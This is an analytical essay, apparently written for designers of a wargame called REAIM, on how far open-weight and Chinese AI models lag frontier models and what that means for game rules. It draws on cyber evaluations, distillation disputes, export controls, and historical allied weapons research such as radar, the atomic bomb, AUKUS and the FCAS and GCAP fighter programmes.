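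The usual calculation also somewhat understates how far behind the follower is. As the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) describes it in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the calculation takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored 51 on another general index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60. The calculation shows how long ago a closed model reached GLM-5.2's level, but it doesn't estimate how long Z.AI would need to reach 60.

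Release dates are an imperfect guide too, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, so its real lead can be longer than the public one. Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests, which may make a follower look closer than it is.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Its main test has 70 short tasks, which range from novice level for technically minded people to expert level for those with at least ten years' experience. A model gets five attempts at each task.

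On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps in the right order. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. It also made little effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

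AISI warns that its results can't be extended to other abilities. Measurements published later in 2026 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* support this warning, because the lag varies from test to test.

| Test | What the lag refers to | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| General index, yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 compared with GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
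| Short cyber tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 compared with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | GLM-5.2 compared with Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 compared with the best closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, Epoch AI | Open-weight models in general | About 7 months |

These lags are all far shorter than China's twelve-year lag with the stealth fighter, or even America's three-year lag with the Shahed. A leader with a lead of a few months may be tempted to skimp on safety, as some of the formal models predict.

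### Why a short lag doesn't show that the leader helped

Two laboratories that can't see each other's work may still succeed close together by luck alone. If each has the same small chance of success every day and needs 12 months on average, the second will finish within four months of the first 28% of the time.

Published lags usually compare the leader with the fastest follower, which makes a short lag even more likely. With five isolated followers instead of one, the chance that at least one finishes within four months is 81%, and the fastest finishes an average of 2.4 months after the leader, even though none of them has learned anything from the leader.

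Real developers also have many of the same inputs. They read the same papers, train their models on the same public text and often use the same make of chip. When a new paper or a better chip makes an ability possible, several of them can reach it at about the same time. DeepSeek's early work on GRPO suggests that the company was already working towards a reasoning model before OpenAI announced one. The announcement may have sped up DeepSeek's work, but we can't tell by how much from the four-month lag.

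If shared inputs explain most of the short lags, the prior-developer bonus is the wrong rule for language models, and a base chance that rises every turn for everybody would be better. Under that rule, a leader would gain very little by keeping its research secret, so players would learn a quite different lesson.

One way to test how much a follower depends on a leader is to take something away from the follower and see whether it slows down. American companies and the US government have tried this in several ways, but never in a controlled experiment.

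### Attempts to slow the spread

Starting with o1, OpenAI showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring a model's unedited thoughts. DeepSeek still developed a reasoning model. If its account of R1-Zero is accurate, hiding the text was hardly an obstacle, because R1-Zero learned to reason without it.

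Hiding a model's reasoning may still have made later copying more expensive. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. If so, both companies thought the reasoning was worth having. Nobody has published an estimate of how much hiding it delays a follower.

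Export controls on chips reduce a follower's computing power, which in the game lowers its base chance, whereas secrecy lowers the bonus. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 Nvidia H800s, according to heise online. Nvidia had designed this chip for the Chinese market to stay within the American limits of the time. A modest number of second-best chips was therefore enough to add reasoning to an existing model. The controls may still have held DeepSeek back, since nobody knows what it would have built with better chips.

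Enforcement has been patchy. In February 2026 the US government believed that DeepSeek had trained its next model in Inner Mongolia on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*. Washington later blacklisted a company called Megaspeed over concerns that it was diverting advanced chips to China, but Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports doubts about how much the listing would achieve. Smuggling shows that some chips get past the controls, but it also suggests that the controls constrain Chinese companies, because a company that had enough legal chips wouldn't take the risk.

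Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

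A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. A developer's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months and six months old if it releases one a year, so the average lag would grow by about three months even if each new model came as close to the leaders as before. The forecast of slower releases came from unnamed sources when the rule was a week old.

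Action against distillation became much more intense during 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three American security agencies said in an advisory that distillation was the core of Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", as CyberScoop reported. They named six companies and dated the activity to at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

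By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, less than 1%, and MiniMax for more than 13 million, but these counts don't show how much the copiers gained. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If that is right, a follower can start learning from a leader's new model within a day.

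The accusers have a commercial interest in restricting their competitors. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He points out that developers everywhere use distillation. They mostly use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, though, and its wide use doesn't settle whether Chinese companies used rivals' models without permission.

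Anthropic has also argued that the copying vindicates chip controls, because Chinese progress depends on American models and copying them at scale takes advanced chips. This argument is a little too convenient, since weak Chinese models would also have counted as proof that the controls worked.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, offers a rough comparison. It isn't among the six companies on the security agencies' list. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The company's leaders evidently believed that distillation saves time, but we can't tell from this how much the ban slowed them.

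The most direct evidence that blocking distillation works is Z.AI's delay in releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that was planned for November 2026. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that month that Chinese developers were suddenly struggling with both the safeguards and the chip restrictions.

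If the source is right, Z.AI was learning from the leaders, and its progress depended on their latest models. That would be diffusion beyond what shared inputs and luck explain. But large models are often late for ordinary reasons, and the evidence is one anonymous account of one delay. Z.AI also partly worked around the problem by releasing GLM-5.4 instead of the delayed model. GLM-5.4 has a quarter as many parameters, but Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

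Developers can also restrict access to their most capable cyber models, which keeps them away from both attackers and rivals who want to copy them. Open-weight models seem to be having trouble matching the latest advances in this area. The Decoder reports that the British and American AI institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws but far behind the leading American models. The article's headline suggests that distillation may explain the gap, presumably because a developer that trains its model on a leading model's answers can't learn much from questions the leading model refuses to answer.

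This is only suggestive. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both made unusually large advances in cyber skills in April 2026, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match these advances. OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5 from its release, so restricted access can't be the only reason followers are behind. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The lag ends permanently when somebody publishes an open-weight model at the same level, because nobody can recall the copies.

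### From a model to a military capability

Armed forces have good reason to want open-weight models. They can run one on their own computers without sending anything to the developer, adapt it to their needs, and keep using it if the developer objects.

In the best-known example, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. They tuned it to answer military questions for intelligence work and decision-making, and called the result ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but that did not stop them. They had published their work in June 2024, almost a year after Meta released the version they used. Their paper gave no evidence that any unit had put ChatBIT into service.

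By 2025 Chinese military interest had moved to Chinese models. That October, Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology, and that army tenders and patents also mentioned DeepSeek. A tender shows what an army wants to buy, and a patent may never become a product. In 2026 Anthropic warned that foreign laboratories could feed abilities distilled from American models into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, but it didn't identify a weapon or unit that had benefited.

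These cases show that armies can easily get access to models, but they are poor evidence of military capability, since even civilian users can find that a model with excellent scores isn't much use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work, while the open-weight models of 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but they are right that R1 was less useful than its scores implied, even though it matched o1 on a mathematics exam.

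An army has more to do than a company before it can rely on a model. It needs its own data to adapt the model, computers that work near the fighting, and links to sensors and weapons. It also has to find out when the model fails, ideally before an enemy does, and train officers to recognize these failures. Downloading a model provides none of these things, so Gilli and Gilli's argument about stealth aircraft still applies, but more to the system around the model than to the model itself.

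An open-weight model is also available to both sides. If a company publishes one that plans supply routes well, Korbash and Idaska get it on the same day, and the advantage goes to the army that first reorganises its logistics around it. The REAIM game could represent this by giving the capability to every faction and requiring a die roll before a faction can put it on a unit.

Cyber operations come closest to an exception, because they depend mostly on software and need no vehicle to carry it. Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. One long attempt at a simulated network attack cost AISI an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models it compared. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

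## Joint research by allies: radar, the bomb, AUKUS and fighter aircraft

The Soviet Union and China learned from leading countries that did not want to share what they knew. Allies can choose to share their knowledge, and the REAIM game gives them a flat 10-point joint-research bonus for doing so. The results of real partnerships have varied widely. One gave the Allies much better radar within a few years, while another spent nine years and billions of euros without building an aircraft that could fly.

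### Radar in 1940

In September 1940, the chemist Sir Henry Tizard led a small mission that took many of Britain's military secrets to Washington. The most valuable was the cavity magnetron, a device small enough to hold in one hand that produces strong radio waves about ten centimetres long. With waves that short, a radar can fit inside an aircraft and pick out something as small as a surfaced submarine. John Randall and Harry Boot had got their first magnetron working at the University of Birmingham that February.

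American scientists had already formed a committee on short-wave radar, but they had no transmitter powerful enough for their plans. The magnetron was roughly a thousand times as powerful as their best tube. Britain had the magnetron, but its physicists and electronics factories were overstretched and within range of German bombers. The United States supplied people and production. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened its Radiation Laboratory within about two months, and the laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people.

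Tizard had argued for handing over the secrets without bargaining first, because he thought goodwill would bring Britain more than haggling. He also sent people along with the papers, which turned out to matter. When engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories X-rayed the sample magnetron, they found eight cavities, while the British drawings showed six. Edward Bowen, the physicist who had looked after the sample on the voyage, had to ask Britain which was right. (Both were, because the makers had changed the design.)

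It's hard to say how many points this partnership was worth. Japanese engineers had built similar tubes on their own, so the Americans would probably have built them without it too. But they would have done so later, in the middle of a war, and Britain would have had far fewer sets. Ten points seems low for a case in which each side had almost exactly what the other lacked.

### A partnership that Congress cut off

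Atomic research began in much the same way. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of British scientists, reported that a uranium bomb was possible and might be ready by the end of 1943. The American official in charge of uranium research locked his copy in a safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in August to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade more influential Americans that the work was urgent.

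That October President Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate the work or even run it jointly. The British thought they were ahead and answered coolly. By July 1942 the minister responsible, Sir John Anderson, was warning Churchill that their early work was a "dwindling asset". When Britain asked for a full partnership, the Americans no longer needed one, and in early 1943 they stopped passing on most of their results. The joint-research bonus has no such deadline, but the British case suggests that a partner whose main contribution is knowledge should join before its ally acquires that knowledge independently.

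The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 restored cooperation. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it. About two dozen British scientists went to Los Alamos, where they helped develop the theory and the shaped explosives that compressed the plutonium. The United States provided the factories and nearly all the money. Canada joined as a third partner and supplied uranium and a site for reactor research.

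General Groves later called the British contribution helpful but not vital, though he also thought that without Britain's interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. Both judgments can be right, because Britain contributed most at the start, by convincing a better-equipped partner to try. REAIM's bonus to the chance of success leaves out this persuasion, because a project gets the bonus only after somebody has decided to fund it.

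Britain helped to build the first atomic bomb but did not get one, whereas the partners in a joint REAIM project presumably all have the capability once it succeeds. In August 1946 the McMahon Act banned sharing American nuclear secrets with any other country, and most members of Congress who passed it had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. Talks on resuming cooperation failed in 1950 after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos with the British team.

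Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. By Hymans's count, this took six years, two more than the Soviet Union needed with only spies and published material to draw on. The Soviet Union put far more money and labour into its programme, but Britain also had to work out much of the plutonium process for itself, because the Americans had kept British scientists away from the production plants during the partnership.

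Congress changed the law in 1958, and the United States and Britain signed an agreement on sharing nuclear weapons technology that July. The first Soviet satellite had alarmed the US government, and Britain had by then tested a hydrogen bomb. The United States was more willing to help once Britain had shown that it could build such a weapon alone.

### What partners cost

A common rule of thumb says that the total cost of developing a weapon grows with the square root of the number of partners. If one country would pay C to develop it alone, n countries together pay:

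total cost = C × √n

If the partners split the cost equally, each pays C / √n. Two partners pay 141% of the national cost between them, or 71% each. Four pay 200%, or 50% each. Each new partner saves the others money, but less than the one before. The second cuts a country's share by 29% of the national cost, the third by 13% and the fourth by 8%.

The National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, gives five estimates that can be compared with this rule. In each case, British officials had compared a joint project's cost with that of a national alternative before approving the joint project.

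| Programme | Partners | Total cost, estimated | Total cost, by the rule | Equal share, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143% | 141% | 72% |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141% | 141% | 71% |
| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 161% | 173% | 54% |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179% | 173% | 60% |
| Eurofighter aircraft | 4 | 196% | 200% | 49% |

On average, these figures imply that cost grows with the number of partners to the power of 0.49, which is suspiciously close to the rule's 0.5. The figures are forecasts, and nobody can check what the national alternatives would have cost because they were never built. If the officials used the square-root rule to make some of the estimates, the close fit isn't evidence for the rule.

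Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, tested the wider belief that extra partners make a project inefficient. They found no evidence that development takes longer with more partners, and a comparison of Airbus with Boeing supported this finding. Their sample was small and they measured time, so their result doesn't refute a rule about cost. Four countries could finish as fast as two but spend more because they duplicate more work.

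Joint programmes do duplicate work, which Hartley, in *The Economics of Smart Defense*, blames on the way partners divide it and the separate organisations each keeps to manage it. Each government wants its own companies to get as much work as it pays for, including some of the most advanced parts, so contracts go to companies from whichever country is owed work. Consultants for the National Audit Office (NAO) estimated that joint programmes get only about half the savings from large-scale production that national ones do. A later NAO report (2011) called the management of the Eurofighter, by then known as the Typhoon, complex and inefficient.

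Conflicting needs raise costs even without national work shares. In *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?*, Lorell, Kennedy and colleagues (2013) studied American aircraft that two or more of the armed services developed together. Nine years into full development, cost estimates for these joint programmes had risen by 65% on average, against 24% for single-service programmes. One design had to satisfy services that wanted different things, which made it heavier and riskier. The comparison covers only a handful of programmes, and allies could well do worse than services under one government, which, for instance, need no export licences from each other.

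Britain's experience differed in that most of the extra cost was planned from the start. Project managers blamed cooperation for £145 million of a £1.3 billion overrun on joint development. The National Audit Office calls this 2% of the overrun, though it is 11%. Either share is small, and £100 million of the £145 million came from one dispute over German worries about the Eurofighter's price.

Delays were harder to foresee. The 36 joint programmes Britain was then buying into were running an average of 28 months late, and managers attributed 11 of those months to cooperation. Much of the delay came from waiting for partners to approve or fund the next stage. When Germany cut its order for an artillery-tracking radar from 28 sets to five, the price per set rose by a quarter, and resolving this took 42 months. The Eurofighter partners took four years to agree on detailed requirements. A frigate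 programme and a missile programme allowed no time for that step, and cooperation on both collapsed.

None of this affects a joint project in the REAIM game, but including it would change less than one might expect. Under the square-root rule, each of two partners would pay 71% of the price of a project. At the 50% chance that the bonus gives them, they would need two attempts on average, so each would spend the price of 1.4 projects to get the capability, compared with 2.5 for a faction working alone at 40%. The game skips several years between turns, so an average delay of 11 months would not matter, but four years of argument would set the partners back a whole turn.

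Joint research is much easier than joint development, because the partners don't have to agree on a finished weapon. The National Audit Office reports that Britain was spending about £40 million a year on joint research programmes in the late 1990s and getting technology worth about £200 million. The ministry's own experts supplied these values, which the auditors treat as subjective. Sharing results could produce this five-to-one return even if working together didn't improve the research. If five countries each put in £40 million and all of them get all the results, each receives £200 million worth of research. Most of the benefit in the game also comes from sharing.

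### AUKUS

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the AUKUS partnership in 2021. Its Pillar I is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI and autonomous vehicles, so it comes closest to the kind of research that REAIM players pay for.

The AUKUS partners held an early AI trial in England in April 2023. Drones from the three countries flew as a swarm to find and track military vehicles. According to the British government, the teams retrained the software during the flight and exchanged AI models between their aircraft. If that worked as described, the partners shared a result within minutes. But the trial used only a few drones, and little effort was made to hide the vehicles.

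Results that forces can use have taken much longer. National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026) notes that Pillar II has been criticized for slow progress. Its first "signature project" came only in May 2026. The project will produce sensors, weapons and other payloads for uncrewed underwater vehicles, with the first due in service in 2027.

The partners have set up this project so that they need to agree on little. According to ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project*, each country will first develop its own payloads, which must fit the others' vehicles, and joint payloads will come later. The Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* announced, after a week of joint trials off San Diego in October, that Britain is leading three payloads, including a sonar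 that makes detailed images. A REAIM player would probably describe the first stage as three separate projects with a promise to exchange the results. The partners avoid arguing over a common design but duplicate some work.

On 13 September 2026 the British and American navies launched an unarmed torpedo from Excalibur, an experimental British uncrewed submarine, off Scotland. The United States and Australia had already developed the torpedo together (Rafidiarimanda, 2026, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*), and compatible equipment allowed Britain to contribute a vehicle to launch it.

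Export licences were an obstacle to the partnership. American law treats showing a technical drawing to a foreign engineer as an export, even if the engineer works for a close ally. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with the other two countries from licensing, though it kept a list of technologies that still need permission. In May 2026, almost five years after the partnership began, the three governments still saw a need to widen the exemption and promised to do so. This suggests that joint research can depend heavily on rules unrelated to the research itself.

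The bigger weakness may be in getting equipment into service after a trial succeeds, a step the game skips when a roll succeeds. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a policy brief by Bryce Barros for the Australian think tank ASPI, warns that Pillar II could generate a lot of activity without regularly putting equipment into service. Barros wants the partners to start from a shared military problem and judge themselves by how long it takes to field a solution.

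### Two European fighters

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. The partners planned to field a new fighter around 2040, together with drones and a connecting network, at a cost of up to €100 billion. In June 2026 Germany and France gave up on the fighter. By then they and Spain had committed about €3.4 billion and had no flyable demonstrator, according to The French Dispatch's *The Death of FCAS*. The drones and the network may continue.

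The companies could not agree on who was in charge. Dassault, which makes the French Rafale, was supposed to lead work on the aircraft, but Airbus, which represented Germany, wanted a more balanced partnership. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie* cites a German report that Dassault refused to give Airbus patents and sensitive information, and adds that the two fought over how to divide the revenue. The French Dispatch, an opinionated newsletter, instead accuses Germany and Airbus of preparing their exit while blaming the French.

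Dassault's caution makes sense whoever was to blame. The company could already build a fighter from start to finish, so it had more to teach its partners than to learn from them, and Airbus has a large share in the Eurofighter, which competes with Dassault's Rafale for export orders. An earlier joint fighter project involving Dassault had also failed. The RAF's *Eurofighter Typhoon*, a history of that aircraft's origins, says the project collapsed in 1981, partly because of differences with France over leadership and the choice of engine.

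The countries also wanted different aircraft. In February 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and that Germany didn't (Space Daily, *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'*, 2026). President Macron's office replied that these needs had existed from the start. That is a fair reply to Merz, but it makes the original decision to share a single design look worse.

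Britain, Italy and Japan are still developing a rival aircraft through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which they want in service by 2035. Each country has one lead company for the aircraft and another for the engine (UK Defence Journal, *GCAP door open to new partners after FCAS collapse*). Britain and Italy had already built two fighters together. Britain's parliamentary defence committee has warned the partners not to repeat a mistake made with the Typhoon, whose joint management bodies lacked the authority to make decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Global Combat Air Programme*, 2025).

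It is too early to call GCAP a success, since FCAS also looked healthy for several years. Months of delay in British funding have already frustrated the other partners and raised fears for the 2035 date, according to EurAsian Times' *Potential Fiasco?* (2026).

By late October 2026 Airbus was seeking a deal with GCAP, according to Euronews' *Airbus vise un accord sur le chasseur UK-Japon-Italie après l'échec du projet* (2026). If Germany joined and the partners shared costs equally, each would pay roughly 50% of the cost of a national project instead of 58%, by the square-root rule. But the three current partners would have a fourth government to satisfy and another large company that wants advanced work. The actual saving would also be smaller, because the rule assumes that everyone pays from the beginning.

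Before FCAS collapsed, Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending* discussed merging the two programmes. By the same rule, one project with six partners would cost 29% less than two with three partners each. The article supports exploring a merger but says BAE Systems and Dassault would probably share the work equally, which might not be efficient. Dassault's experience with Airbus suggests that even an equal split may be hard to achieve.

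### Is a flat bonus fair?

The rule adds nothing for a third or fourth partner, and this is the sounder half of it. Each extra partner brings smaller savings than the one before, along with another set of needs and another parliament that can withhold money. Nothing in the evidence suggests that every new ally improves the odds by the same amount.

The rule works much less well for judging what kind of partner helps, as an invented example shows. Suppose a drone swarm needs both good software and good aircraft. Schiller has a 70% chance of getting the aircraft right and a 20% chance of getting the software right, and ALGOR's chances are reversed. Each succeeds alone 14% of the time (70% × 20%). If each does the part it is good at, they succeed 49% of the time (70% × 70%), a gain of 35 points. If ALGOR had the same strengths and weaknesses as Schiller, dividing the work would gain them nothing.

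The magnetron belongs near the top of that range and FCAS at the bottom for Dassault, which had little to learn from its partner about building a fighter. A research manager could represent this by giving no bonus to partners that start with the same capabilities and 20 or 30 points to partners that start with different ones. A third partner would then count if it brought something new, as Canada did with its uranium.

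Joint research helps some partners even more than this. Heuninckx (2008), in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe*, argues that most European states can get complex weapons only by buying them from the United States or by sharing the cost with neighbours. A country that could never afford to develop a fighter has no chance of building one alone, though the game might set its chance at 40%. If GCAP works, at least some of its members will have built an aircraft that they could not have built without joint research.

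A flat bonus also leaves out the risk that the partnership fails. If a joint project had a one-in-five chance of breaking up before the roll, its chance of success would fall from 50% to 40%, the same as each faction had alone. The partners would still save money, but they would lose the whole bonus. One in five is a plausible guess for projects on the scale of a fighter.

### When the partners are rivals

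Korbash and Idaska get the same 10-point bonus for working together as Korbash and Schiller do. All the partnerships above were between friendly governments, and the worst trouble in FCAS came from two competing companies. States that might fight each other have a stronger reason to hold back, so the bonus is least believable for them.

Rivals do sometimes cooperate on weapons. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks or military aircraft. From the mid-1920s until 1933, Germany secretly trained pilots and tested tanks in the Soviet Union, which in return learned from German officers and engineers. Each had something the other needed, just as Britain and the United States did in 1940. By 1941 Germany and the Soviet Union were at war, and both armies had benefited from what they learned. Complementary skills can therefore lead rivals to cooperate,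 but each is also helping to arm a possible enemy.

Rivals have less to fear from research that makes both of them safer. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to compare ways of estimating its size, which they could do without teaching each other how to build a better bomb. The measurements helped the two governments agree on how to check a treaty that limited underground tests, which came into force in 1990.

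In the formal models, too, joint planning raises research only when the shared benefit outweighs the harm each side sees in the other's strength. For Korbash and Idaska, joint work on testing whether a targeting system confuses an ambulance with a tank might meet that condition, but joint work on a better targeting system probably wouldn't. Nearly all of the game's 26 capabilities are things that one side would rather the other didn't have. To give the rivals believable reasons to cooperate, a research manager could add a few projects on verification or accident prevention and limit the joint-research bonus between the two states to those projects.
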